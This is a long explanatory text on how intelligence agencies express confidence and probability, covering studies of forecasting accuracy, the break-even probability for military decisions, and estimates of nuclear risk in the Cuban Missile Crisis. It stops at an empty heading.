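American intelligence reports usually rate confidence in the basis for a judgment as high, moderate or low, but agencies have never fully agreed on what these levels mean. A National Intelligence University study (ODNI 2024), released five years after its researchers finished gathering information, traces the history. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for a judgment's likelihood and letters for the analyst's trust in the sources, but it dropped the experiment. By the early 2000s confidence levels were appearing more often in estimates but were not defined.

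In one of those estimates, from October 2002, analysts judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programs. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that this could have meant either that the analysts thought the claim about 90 percent likely, or that they thought it about 60 percent likely and nearly all agreed. Morell later wrote that the analysts' biggest mistake was failing to ask themselves rigorously how confident they were.

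The 2007 version of Directive 203 was supposed to fix this by requiring analysts to state their confidence level, explain its basis and connect it to gaps and contradictions in the reporting, but it did not define the levels. Every agency gave most weight to the quality of the sources, but some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk that an enemy was deceiving them. Senior readers complained, and in 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, issued guidance that defined confidence as the analyst's degree of conviction, based mainly on trust in the sources. The 2015 directive adopted that guidance's rule against mixing likelihood and confidence in one sentence. According to the ODNI study, the confusion continued, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The study offered four options, which were to improve the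 guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it or do nothing, but recommended none of them.

Senior officials also mixed up probability and confidence. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called the Abbottabad estimates percentages "of confidence". Phrases like "60 percent confident" are natural English, but they leave the reader unsure whether the number describes the chance that bin Laden was there or the quality of the evidence.

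An example in the university's study shows how hard it is to keep probability and confidence apart. The study calls it nonsensical to write that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and then add that the analysts have low confidence in this. Yet the CIA told President George W. Bush something very similar in 2007 about a nuclear reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar. Michael Hayden, then the agency's director, recalled being sure that the reactor was part of a weapons program. But his analysts could not find the rest of the program, so he could offer the judgment only "with low confidence". Hayden could reasonably hold both positions, because his near certainty came from what he already believed about Syria and secret reactors, and he had little direct evidence. Bush decided not to strike because his policy required an imminent threat and the estimate did not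 support one.

### Three kinds of confidence

Friedman and Zeckhauser think the word "confidence" causes trouble because it covers three separate things: how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable people could disagree about the estimate, and how much new information might change it. The last, which they call *responsiveness*, is closest to "analytic confidence" as used in this reference.

By April 2011 the three measures of confidence conflicted in the case of Abbottabad. The evidence was circumstantial and the advisers' estimates were far apart, so confidence was low in those two respects. But Leon Panetta, the CIA's director, told Obama that the agency was probably close to the limit of what it could learn in the near term. New information was therefore unlikely to change the estimate much, and in that respect confidence was high. An analyst who had to choose one label could have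 defended either "low" or "high". A president who heard "low confidence" might have asked for another month of surveillance, from which he would have learned very little.

To find out whether officials respond to these differences, Friedman and Zeckhauser ran an experiment with 223 national security professionals at the National War College in Washington. Most were American military officers, about a third were civilians, and some were officers from other countries. Each read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to restrict air travel because of a reported terrorist plot. In the rescue story, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a certain compound at either 60 or 75 percent. They had either little reliable evidence or a lot, disagreed either slightly or significantly, and either did or did not think that more investigation could substantially change their estimate.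 The researchers varied these four details at random and asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed with statements such as "Decision makers should approve this proposal".

Participants were more willing to act when the probability was higher, when the analysts agreed with one another, and when new information was unlikely to change the estimate (low responsiveness). More reliable evidence also seemed to increase support for acting, but that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Responsiveness had about twice as large an effect on whether participants supported waiting for more information as on any other question. The table shows average support for waiting.

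| | Estimate could change substantially | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree significantly | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts disagree little | 5.19 | 4.31 |

When more investigation could change the estimate, the officials wanted to wait, whether or not the analysts agreed. When it could not, they were more willing to act, but much less so if the analysts disagreed. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this a sensible two-step rule. It is sensible if the analysts might use the time to resolve their disagreement, or if the public would object to acting on a contested judgment. Otherwise, the officials wanted to wait for information that the scenario said would not come. A leader whose advisers disagree could easily make the same mistake.

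The experiment shows that officials notice the distinctions without any training, but the stories were short and nothing was at stake, so we can't conclude that officials make better decisions as a result. In a second survey, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated all three kinds of confidence for each one. They gave all three the same rating only 17 percent of the time, so analysts should also be able to tell the three kinds apart.

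### Stating how far the figure could move

Friedman and Zeckhauser propose replacing the confidence label with a forecast of how the estimate itself might change. The analyst picks a period, such as a month, and states what the estimate might be at the end of it and how likely each value is. Their three examples all begin with a 70 percent chance that bin Laden is in the compound.

| What the analysts expect within a month | Possible new estimates |
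|---|---|
| No useful new information | 60, 70 or 80 percent, all equally likely |
| Small changes | 80 percent (a 75% chance), 50 percent (20%) or 0 (5%) |
| Possibly a definite answer | 100 percent (a 35% chance), 0 (15%) or still 70 percent (50%) |

A leader who heard only "70 percent" would treat these situations alike. Waiting would gain little in the first, but in the last it would give an even chance of knowing for certain within a month. Whether that is worth the delay depends on what might go wrong in the meantime. For example, bin Laden might notice the surveillance and leave.

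The possible new estimates must average to the present one. In the second example, 0.75 × 80 + 0.20 × 50 + 0.05 × 0 = 70. If an analyst says 70 percent today but expects, on average, to say 80 next month, she already has reason to believe 80 and should say so now. A supervisor can use this rule to check quickly whether an estimate is consistent.

The whole message to Obama in April 2011 could have been three sentences long: "There is about a 70 percent chance that bin Laden is living in the compound. Our individual estimates range from 40 to 95 percent, mainly because we disagree about how much to trust circumstantial evidence. We do not expect anything we could learn in the next month to move the 70 percent figure below 60 or above 80."

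Officials can also easily use an unexplained confidence label to discredit an assessment. After American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, a preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency leaked to the press. The agency judged that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by only a few months, whereas President Trump had said within hours of the bombing, when there was even less evidence, that they had "obliterated" the sites. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth played the assessment down by stressing that it was preliminary and low-confidence. The low confidence meant that the agency had little evidence so soon after the strikes, and that the real delay could turn out to be longer or shorter. It did not mean that the judgment was probably wrong, or that the damage was probably greater.

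The agency could have made its assessment harder to dismiss by saying how much new evidence might change it. For example (the figures are invented), it might have written that there was a 70 percent chance that Iran could resume enriching uranium within six months, and that a month of satellite images and intercepted messages could lower that estimate to 40 percent or raise it to 90 percent.

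## Checking how accurate the estimators are

An adviser can state the odds clearly and still be bad at judging them. A leader can find this out only from the adviser's record, because a single outcome proves very little. If an adviser estimates a 70 percent chance that the enemy will attack and no attack comes, the adviser may have misjudged the enemy or just been unlucky.

### Scoring a record

A longer record helps separate bad judgment from bad luck. Suppose a staff has called ten unrelated events 70 percent likely and only five have happened. A perfectly calibrated staff would see five or fewer happen about 15 percent of the time. If only fifty out of a hundred such events happen, bad luck is no longer a believable explanation.

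The Brier score turns such a record into one number, with lower scores being better. Suppose advisers call a set of statements 90 percent likely, but only 57 percent of them are true. Each true statement scores (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, and each false one scores (0 − 0.9)², or 0.81. The average is 0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81, or about 0.354. If the advisers had said 57 percent each time, they would have averaged about 0.245. Even saying 50 percent each time, which expresses no view either way, would have scored 0.25, much better than their actual score.

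Advisers cannot expect to improve their Brier scores by misreporting what they think. Someone who believes an event is 70 percent likely expects a score of 0.21 from saying so, and a worse score of 0.25 from saying 50 or 90 percent. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) recommends the score partly for this reason.

Besides calibration, good forecasters need *discrimination*, which means giving higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that do not. A weather forecaster who predicts a 10 percent chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains one day in ten, is perfectly calibrated but never tells anyone which days will be wet. The Brier score rewards both skills.

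Scores on different kinds of question are not comparable. The best possible forecaster would average 0.25 on tosses of a fair coin, but about 0.07 on whether the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace. Similarly, a staff that forecasts coups in stable countries will probably score better than one that forecasts ceasefires, even if it is less skilled.

### Quick judgments by 1,894 officials

Friedman's 2025 study of overconfidence contains by far the largest public collection of probability judgments by national security officials. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 people at four military colleges in Canada, Europe and the United States made 63,130 judgments. The participants came from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and about three-quarters were serving military officers. Each person judged 30 to 40 statements, mostly about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense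 than the rest of the world combined.

When the officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true about 57 percent of the time. Statements they considered 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them scored worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering "50 percent" to everything. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge.

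Answering in words instead of numbers did not reduce overconfidence. Some officials used a scale of terms like those in American intelligence reports, and 32 percent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. Officials were even more overconfident on the smaller set of questions about future events than on the questions about facts, though that may be because the future questions were harder.

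The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were shown. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that the Islamic State had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. The two averages should add up to about 100 percent. Across 280 such questions, the opposite versions added up to 110 percent on average. A staff that asks only "Will they attack?" may therefore get a higher figure than one that also asks "Will they hold back?" It is safer to ask for the chance of each main possibility and check that the answers add up to 100 percent.

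Two minutes of training improved officials' scores. Friedman showed 689 randomly chosen officials how overconfident earlier groups had been. They averaged 0.274 (lower is better), while 643 officials who did not see this information averaged 0.291. Nearly all the improvement came from the trained officials being less certain. But they still scored worse than 0.250, and because each person took only one survey, Friedman could not measure how long the effect lasted.

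The study's main limitation is that participants gave quick survey answers without researching the questions, consulting a colleague or defending a draft to a manager. Friedman presents the results as a measure of intuition, and argues that intuition matters because first impressions influence later analysis and leaders often decide without much analysis. His example is the Bush administration, whose senior members relied on intuitive assumptions about how easily the army could stabilize Iraq.

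### The record of finished intelligence

Forecasts in finished reports can be much more accurate. Researchers could check those of the Canadian unit that put scores out of ten beside its probability words. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) compared 1,514 of the unit's forecasts about the Middle East and Africa, made from 2005 to 2011, with what happened. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Barnes had run the unit, but two outside experts judged the outcomes.

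About 94 percent of the forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent, and the average Brier score was 0.074. Mandel and Barnes broke that score into three parts:

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

The first number is what the analysts would have scored by giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. The second is how much they improved on that score by telling likely events from unlikely ones. The third is the penalty for imperfect calibration, which was small and came mostly from *underconfidence*, meaning that events the analysts called likely happened even more often than they had said. They were most underconfident on the harder questions and the ones that mattered more to policymakers.

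Mandel and Barnes had to leave out many forecasts. About 16 percent of all the forecasts had no number because the analysts had used words like "could" or "might", and about a fifth of the rest were worded too loosely to tell clearly whether they had come true. When the researchers scored the omitted forecasts as best they could, the average score rose only to 0.090 or 0.097. A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found good calibration and some underconfidence, and no sign that the analysts had done well mainly because their topics were easy.

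American records show less accuracy. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) checked 199 judgments from National Intelligence Estimates written between 1957 and 1966 about which countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Nearly 80 percent were correct, but the early ones were poor. The table, based on data from Miller's online appendix, shows how often the more confident judgments were right.

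| Probability stated | True, 1957–58 | True, 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6 of 17 | 25 of 33 |
| 95% | 4 of 5 | 9 of 11 |
| 100% | 6 of 14 | 29 of 31 |

In the 1950s the analysts repeatedly and wrongly expected countries such as Sweden, Japan and West Germany to seek nuclear weapons. By 1960 they were doing much better, and Miller concludes that they had learned from their mistakes. In 1960 the CIA wrote a "validity study" of its 1958 estimate, which suggests that someone was checking the estimates for accuracy. Miller also considered whether new spy satellites, staff turnover or vaguer wording explained the improvement, and found little support for any of them. Many of the 199 judgments concern the same few countries, so they are much weaker evidence than 199 unrelated cases would be.

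Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner studied 99 forecasts from more recent American reports. As Friedman summarizes their results, the forecasts were overconfident in some areas, underconfident in others and poorly calibrated overall. The reports expressed the odds in words, so experienced analysts estimated the percentages those words implied. When these readers took a report to mean a chance of roughly 70 percent, the event happened only a third of the time. But on about a quarter of the forecasts with more than one reader, the readers' estimates were at least 50 percentage points apart, so some of the apparent error may come from how people read the reports.

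### Why the findings differ

Preparation probably explains part of the gap between Friedman's officials and the Canadian analysts. The Canadians specialized in the regions they wrote about, and managers and other experts reviewed their drafts. Mandel and Barnes think the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to several skeptical audiences.

The questions also differed. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones. Friedman's officials had to answer the questions they were given, while intelligence analysts can partly choose what they predict and how they phrase it. The Canadian follow-up makes it less likely that easy topics explain the good scores, but no study has tested the same people on the same questions in both a quick survey and a full assessment, so nobody knows how much of the difference comes from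 the review process.

This affects how a leader should adjust the odds. Friedman advises treating a "likely" outcome as closer to 60 percent than 90, and applying the same correction to other people's advice. That seems sensible for a general's immediate answer in a meeting, but it would have made the good forecasts in the Canadian reports worse. Mandel and Barnes improved those forecasts by making them *more* extreme, for example by changing 75 percent to 90. This reduced the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies from about 13 points to 5. They warn other agencies not to copy this without first studying their own forecasts. Their method also changed 90 percent to 100, which no leader deciding on a war should treat as certainty.

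None of these records covers the finished estimates that military planners make of their own operations. A leader who is told that a raid has an 80 percent chance of success usually has no comparable evidence of how often raids given those odds have succeeded. If the planners were overconfident, their estimates would make a war look safer than it is.

### What training and selection can do

The best evidence on how to make forecasters more accurate comes from the Good Judgment Project, one of five university teams in the American forecasting tournament. Its forecasters were also overconfident, but only moderately. Events they called 95 percent likely happened about 85 percent of the time, whereas statements Friedman's officials considered 95 percent likely were true 62 percent of the time. The two groups answered different questions, so the comparison is rough.

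Mellers, Ungar and colleagues tested three ways of improving accuracy in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, and all three worked. They trained people in probability, including how to use base rates and average several estimates; put forecasters in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons; and grouped the superforecasters in elite teams. The probability training took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent, according to *Developing expert political judgment* (2016). Friedman's two-minute version improved them by about 6 percent, though the officials he trained were more overconfident to begin with and so had more room to improve.

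Forecasting skill also lasts. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that individual performance was surprisingly consistent across two years and more than 150,000 forecasts. People who reach the top through luck usually fall back the next year, but *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that the superforecasters did not, two years in a row. Some of their continued success may have come from working in elite teams rather than from their own talent. But an agency that scored its forecasts could also find its best forecasters and put them in teams.

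### Why agencies seldom keep score

*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organizations do not track their forecasts and so do not know how accurate they are. This is partly because analysts seldom give probabilities as numbers and nobody routinely records what happened afterwards. Another reason is fear of what a record might show. American agencies have traditionally argued that keeping one would expose analysts to too much criticism. The most senior people have the most to lose. Philip Tetlock, who helped lead the Good Judgment Project, said at a conference that when high-status forecasters give explicit numbers, "the best they can do is tie" (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

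Smith, Kent's colleague at the CIA, tried to calculate a score for the National Intelligence Estimates and concluded in 1969 that it was impossible. He thought he would have to check at least 25,000 judgments from nearly twenty years, most of them so easy that the score would mean as little as a major league team's batting average against amateurs. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that four people each checking one judgment a day could have kept up. With weekends off, it would have taken about five people, which is still a tiny staff for an intelligence agency.

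Smith's point about easy judgments is stronger, but his alternative was worse. He listed the most important new Soviet weapons and found that analysts had predicted them all in the estimates. This method ignores weapons that analysts predicted but the Soviets never built, so an agency that predicted every possible weapon would get a perfect score.

### What a scoring program needs

A program has to record each estimate when the analyst makes it, including the exact statement, the probability and the date by which someone can check it. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that analysts enter their main judgments in a central database whenever they submit a report. The published report could still express probabilities in words, with the numbers stored for internal use, as the Canadian unit did. Managers should also mark each question's importance in advance, so that nobody can decide after a failure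 that the question was minor.

Friedman and Zeckhauser would let analysts record the outcomes themselves. That would take few resources, but analysts may judge their own forecasts too generously, so using outsiders, as the Canadian study did, seems safer. The agency should also report how many forecasts were too vague to score. Otherwise analysts could protect their average scores by writing "might" whenever they were unsure. To compare two analysts fairly, the agency should give them the same questions.

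An agency that is not ready for any of this could start with a survey like Friedman's. Processing the answers and giving each person feedback took him about twenty minutes per group. The results would show who tends to be too certain, but they could not replace a record of the agency's real forecasts.

### When a warning prevents the event

A warning can be accurate and still look wrong because the government acted on it. Smith raised this problem when he asked how to score an estimate that had led the United States to prevent the event it predicted. Suppose a staff correctly gives each of ten planned attacks a 70 percent chance. The government reinforces the border every time, which cuts the chance to 20 percent, and two attacks take place. The staff now looks badly overconfident, with an average Brier score of 0.41, which is worse than the 0.21 it could have expected if the government had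 done nothing.

The staff can avoid part of the problem by giving conditional probabilities, such as 70 percent if the government does nothing and 20 percent if it sends reinforcements. If the government sends reinforcements, an evaluator can score the second figure but not the first, because nobody will see what the enemy would have done otherwise. Mandel and Barnes left conditional forecasts, which made up 15 percent of the judgments they collected, out of their study. Even a good scoring program will therefore reveal less about conditional estimates than about other kinds, although leaders need conditional estimates most when choosing between action and inaction.

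Analysts can also misuse this excuse by claiming that every false alarm was a disaster averted. An evaluator should record at the time whether the government acted on each warning, and score the ones it acted on separately. The evaluator can also score predictions that the government's response is unlikely to affect. For example, if the staff expects an attack next month, it can estimate the chance that the enemy will move fuel and field hospitals to the border by Friday, before any reinforcements could arrive.

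## Turning a probability into a decision

Even with an accurate estimate of the chance of success, a leader still has to weigh what success would gain against the harm failure would do. A 50 percent chance might be ample for a reconnaissance flight but far too low for an invasion.

### The break-even probability

Let *G* be the gain if an action succeeds and *L* the loss if it fails, both measured against not acting. If the chance of success is *p*, the action gains *pG* and loses (1 − *p*)*L* on average. It is better than not acting when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. Adding *pL* to both sides gives *p*(*G* + *L*) > *L*, and therefore

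*p* > *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

The *break-even probability* is the loss from failure divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from success. If success would gain 3 and failure would lose 2, the break-even probability is 2 ÷ 5, or 40 percent. If failure would instead lose 7, perhaps because a failed raid would bring a neighboring state into the war, it is 7 ÷ 10, or 70 percent. A leader who hears that the chance of success is 55 percent should go ahead in the first case but not in the second.

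Leaders have to compare acting with not acting, which seldom leaves things as they are today. Suppose that, compared with today, success would leave a country 3 points better off, failure would leave it 2 points worse off, and doing nothing would leave it 1 point worse off because the enemy is digging in. Measured against doing nothing, success gains 4 points and failure loses only 1, so the break-even probability of success is 20 percent, rather than the 40 percent found by comparing with today. An official who wants a war can therefore make poor odds look acceptable by exaggerating the danger of waiting, without changing the estimated probability of success.

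Errors in the estimate matter most when they move it across the break-even point. If a general said 90 percent but was as overconfident as the officials in Friedman's survey, the real chance would be about 57 percent. That would justify the operation with the 40 percent threshold but not the one with the 70 percent threshold.

A cautious leader can account for risk by increasing *L*, the loss assigned to failure. Counting failure as a loss of 4 instead of 2, for example, raises the break-even probability from 40 to 57 percent. The probability estimate should stay the same. If an analyst who also fears failure believes the chance of success is 60 percent but reports 50, the leader will reject an operation whose chance of success is above even the higher break-even point.

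### What waiting is worth

Suppose the break-even probability is 40 percent and the staff puts the chance of success between 30 and 50 percent. At 30 percent the operation loses 0.5 on average, and at 50 percent it gains 0.5. If every figure in the range is equally plausible, the leader should treat the chance as 40 percent and has no reason to prefer acting over not acting, or the reverse. If the upper half of the range is more plausible, acting is slightly better.

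The leader may also be able to wait. Suppose two weeks of reconnaissance would show whether the chance of success is 30 or 50 percent, and the two are equally likely. Attacking today would gain nothing on average. After the reconnaissance, the leader would attack if the chance was 50 percent, for an average gain of 0.5, and hold back if it was 30. That gain would come half the time, so waiting is worth 0.25 on average and makes sense if the delay would do less harm than that. If the range had been 50 to 80 percent, the leader would have attacked whatever the reconnaissance found, so the reconnaissance would have added nothing.

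So the same intelligence can be valuable for one decision and useless for another. The table reuses Friedman and Zeckhauser's three examples of how a 70 percent estimate that bin Laden was in the compound might change. For each, it shows the value of waiting a month, before subtracting any harm from the delay, assuming a raid was certain to succeed if he was there.

| Possible estimates after a month | Failure loses 2 (break-even 40%) | Failure loses 7 (break-even 70%) |
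|---|---|---|
| 60, 70 or 80%, equally likely | 0 | 0.33 |
| 80% (a 75% chance), 50% (20%) or 0 (5%) | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 100% (a 35% chance), 0 (15%) or still 70% (50%) | 0.30 | 1.05 |

When failure loses 2, waiting helps only if the agencies discover that it is the wrong house. When failure loses 7, the estimate is at the break-even point, so even a small change in the estimate can settle the decision.

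Delay was much riskier at Abbottabad than at the Syrian reactor at al-Kibar. At Abbottabad, each week gave the residents another chance to notice the surveillance. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that between the autumn of 2010, when Obama asked for more intelligence, and the following spring, the only major element of the uncertainty that changed was the prospect of learning more. The Syrian reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, and the agencies could keep studying it. President Bush held off, although analysts were surer about the reactor than they later were about bin Laden, and Israel destroyed it in 2007. Bush said the threat was not imminent, which was close to saying that waiting would do little harm.

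### The best option may not be good enough

A leader who picks the plan most likely to succeed may still choose one whose chance of success is below its break-even probability. For example, the plan may have a 30 percent chance of success but need 40 percent to break even.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser illustrate this mistake in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* with General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander in Afghanistan in 2009. When he recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers, he told Obama that this would "improve effectiveness" and offered "the best prospect for success in this important mission". His report did not address whether that prospect was good enough to justify sending the soldiers.

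McChrystal did give odds for the alternative, warning in his assessment that without more troops the mission "will likely result in failure", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *More troops or 'failure'*. This meant that the troops were necessary, but not that they would be enough. Suppose success was worth 100, the reinforcements would cost 20 in lives and money whether or not they succeeded, and the chance of success without them was 10 percent. If they raised it to 40 percent, the extra 30 points of probability would be worth 30, more than the cost. If they raised it only to 25 percent, the improvement would be worth 15, less than the cost, and McChrystal's statements are consistent with either case.

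He had some excuse, because Robert Gates, the defense secretary, had asked him to say what he needed "to accomplish the mission that he has been given", according to the U.S. Army's *McChrystal delivers Afghan assessment to U.S., NATO leaders*. Army doctrine also required planners to find the course of action with the best chance of success, but not necessarily to state that chance. Obama had to decide whether the mission was worth its cost, and he could not do that without an estimate of whether the reinforcements would work. He ordered 30,000 more troops that December. Military Strategy Magazine (2013) later argued that stabilizing Afghanistan was not a critical American interest and that the plan was likely to fail, or in other words that both *G* and *p* were too low.

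Friedman calls this mistake "relative probability", according to the CIA's review of *War and Chance*. Friedman finds it in the debates over Vietnam too, along with the related habit of arguing about whether an action is necessary without asking whether it will work.

### Do percentages make officials more willing to take risks?

Critics of percentages fear that a precise figure will look scientific and make leaders bolder. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this in 2015 with 407 students at two American military colleges. About 62 percent were American officers, mostly lieutenant colonels, colonels or their naval equivalents. Another 25 percent were civilians from national security agencies, and the rest were foreign officers.

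At the National War College, 208 students read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a proposal to aid local forces fighting insurgents. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the same odds either in words or as percentages. They also varied whether the odds were pessimistic, neutral or optimistic. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate their support for the action and their support for waiting for more information. Another 199 students, at Air University, read only the neutral version of the hostage story, and 1,458 people recruited online read the full set.

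In the neutral hostage story, the Islamic State was holding three American aid workers, who were "likely" (65 percent) to be in a particular compound in Syria. If they were there, special forces were "very likely" (80 percent) to bring them out alive. There was an even chance that American soldiers would be hurt or killed, and a 35 percent chance of harm to civilians. If the raid failed, the captors would "almost certainly" (95 percent) kill the hostages.

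| Participants | Story | Change in support when odds were percentages |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | All three | −0.10 (not statistically significant) |
| 208 officials | Neutral hostage story | −0.92 |
| 199 officials | Neutral hostage story | −0.81 |
| 1,458 online participants | All three | −0.45 |
| 1,458 online participants | Neutral hostage story | −0.98 |

Among the 199 officials, average support for the raid was 5.33 when probabilities were given in words and 4.52 when they were given as percentages. Average support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with percentages.

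The experiment is good evidence against the critics' fear, because percentages did not consistently increase support for action in any of the stories. But the evidence that percentages make officials more cautious comes almost entirely from one version of one story, though the effect was large and appeared in both groups. Officials often told the researchers that fine differences in probability would not affect their decisions, but the results showed that these differences did.

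One possible explanation is that percentages let readers combine the risks. The chance of rescuing the hostages was 0.65 × 0.80, or 52 percent. The chance that the raid would fail and the captors would then kill them was 0.48 × 0.95, or about 46 percent. Readers can't multiply "likely" by "very likely", and the words make the raid sound much safer. But the researchers did not test this explanation, and they leave open whether participants thought more carefully about the risks or simply distrusted numbers. Extra caution is also not always an improvement. If the break-even probability for the rescue was 40 percent, the officials should have supported a raid with a 52 percent chance of success.

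Officials can be less accurate when they give their estimates as numbers. In a second experiment, the 208 officials assessed questions such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14 percent worse than those who used a seven-word scale, mainly because their answers were more extreme. The gap fell to 6 percent when the researchers scored the words by how people usually interpret them, and among the more accurate half of the officials it was not statistically significant. In Friedman's later and larger survey, officials who used words were also badly overconfident. A leader should therefore ask for percentages, but preferably from people with training or a good record.

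### How readers distort a figure

A reader can treat a high probability as a certainty. Before the 2016 American presidential election, forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70 to 99 percent chance of winning, and many people concluded she was sure to win, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Probabilistic Forecasting Can Mislead Voters About Certainty of Election Outcomes*. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) reports experiments in which such forecasts made people more certain of the result, confused many of them and reduced turnout. Some readers may have taken a high chance of winning to mean a wide margin of victory. A leader could similarly take an 80 percent chance of success to mean an easy war.

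These studies tested voters, who may read forecasts less carefully than officials read a briefing. In the optimistic hostage story, officials who saw an 80 percent chance that the hostages were present were no more supportive than those who saw "very likely". Both groups may still have read too much into the estimate they saw. An adviser can make this mistake harder to make by also stating the chance of failure and describing what failure would look like.

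Some readers make the opposite mistake and ignore the probability because the outcome is so terrible. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, call this *probability neglect*. Suppose a disaster is a loss of 500 on the earlier scale. A one in ten chance of it is an average loss of 50, and a one in ten thousand chance is 0.05. A leader who thinks only about the 500 will treat the two risks alike. Friedman and Zeckhauser also warn against *consequence neglect*, dismissing a disaster because it is unlikely. They base both warnings on intelligence estimates and training texts, not experiments, so this is the least tested of the distortions. It matters most for nuclear escalation, where the odds are small and very hard to estimate.

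Readers also fall back on 50-50 when a question seems too complicated. Friedman and Zeckhauser, who suspected that Obama had done this in 2011, cite research on the habit by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin. They also cite a study by Paul Lehner and colleagues, which found that intelligence forecasts implying even odds were especially inaccurate. If the break-even probability is 70 percent, rounding a 75 percent chance of success down to 50 percent can lead a leader to reject a justified operation. If the break-even probability is 40 percent, rounding a 30 percent chance up to 50 percent can make a bad operation look worthwhile.

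### Lives, territory and reputation on one scale

A leader needs only the ratio of *G* to *L*, and can work backward from the odds to find how large it must be to justify acting. This answers the common objection that nobody can calculate *G* and *L* because soldiers' lives, a province and a country's reputation have no common unit. If the chance of success is 30 percent, acting makes sense only if success would gain more than 70 ÷ 30, or about 2.3, times what failure would lose. In 1961 Kennedy could have asked himself whether overthrowing Castro would do more than twice as much good as a failed landing would do harm.

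A leader who orders an attack has already weighed the possible gains against the possible losses, even if only by instinct. That judgment may be wrong, and other people may reasonably weigh the stakes differently. Two ministers who agree that an assault has a 50 percent chance of success will still disagree about launching it if one rates the loss from failure at 2 and the other rates it at 7. Analysts can't settle that disagreement, but they can use the calculation to show the ministers that they disagree about how bad failure would be, not about the odds.

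The objection is stronger when a leader follows a rule that no gain can override. Friedman and Zeckhauser compare the use of force to a criminal trial, where jurors should convict only if guilt seems likely and the evidence is reliable. A leader who holds a similar principle about war should use it to rule out options before calculating anything.

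## Estimating the odds of nuclear escalation, from 1962 to 2022

Leaders have very little evidence about the most important risk, that a crisis will turn nuclear. Kennedy and his advisers later gave odds for the Cuban Missile Crisis that ranged from one in a hundred to one in two. In the autumn of 2022, American intelligence officers warned President Biden that the chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine might reach 50 percent, while public forecasters mostly gave 16 percent or less. In both cases people were often estimating the odds of different events, so some of the difference between their estimates isn't real disagreement.

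### The figures for October 1962

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed missile sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October, and on 28 October the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. The best-known estimate of the risk of war comes from Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, who wrote in his 1965 biography that Kennedy had put the chance of the Soviets going to war at "between one out of three and even". Martin Hellman (2022), a Stanford engineer who studies nuclear risk, contrasts this with the much lower estimates of two of Kennedy's advisers, McGeorge Bundy and Douglas Dillon. Daniel Ellsberg, a Pentagon consultant during the crisis, later gave a higher figure than either adviser.

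| Who | When | Chance | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, according to Sorensen | Looking back, published 1965 | 33–50% | The Soviets going to war |
| Bundy, national security adviser | 1988 | 1% | A nuclear exchange |
| Dillon, treasury secretary | Looking back | No "real risk" | A nuclear exchange |
| Ellsberg | 2017 | More than 10% on 27 October alone | All-out war |

A war between the United States and the Soviet Union might have stayed conventional, so Kennedy's figure could reasonably be higher than Bundy's. But if both figures were right, the chance that such a war would turn nuclear was only 2 or 3 percent (0.01 ÷ 0.50 or 0.01 ÷ 0.33). That seems far too low for a war that began over nuclear missiles, so the two men probably disagreed about how dangerous the crisis was.

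Historians have offered few estimates of their own. The Harvard Gazette (2007) attributed odds of between one in three and even to "historians", but this is almost certainly Kennedy's figure. The historian Barton Bernstein, in the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, wrote only that the odds of war "seemed quite high" after Kennedy announced the blockade. Hellman also thinks the worst month of the crisis probably accounted for more than 10 percent of the total risk of nuclear war over 66 years of the nuclear age, which would make it at least 75 times as dangerous as an average month.

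### What Washington did not know

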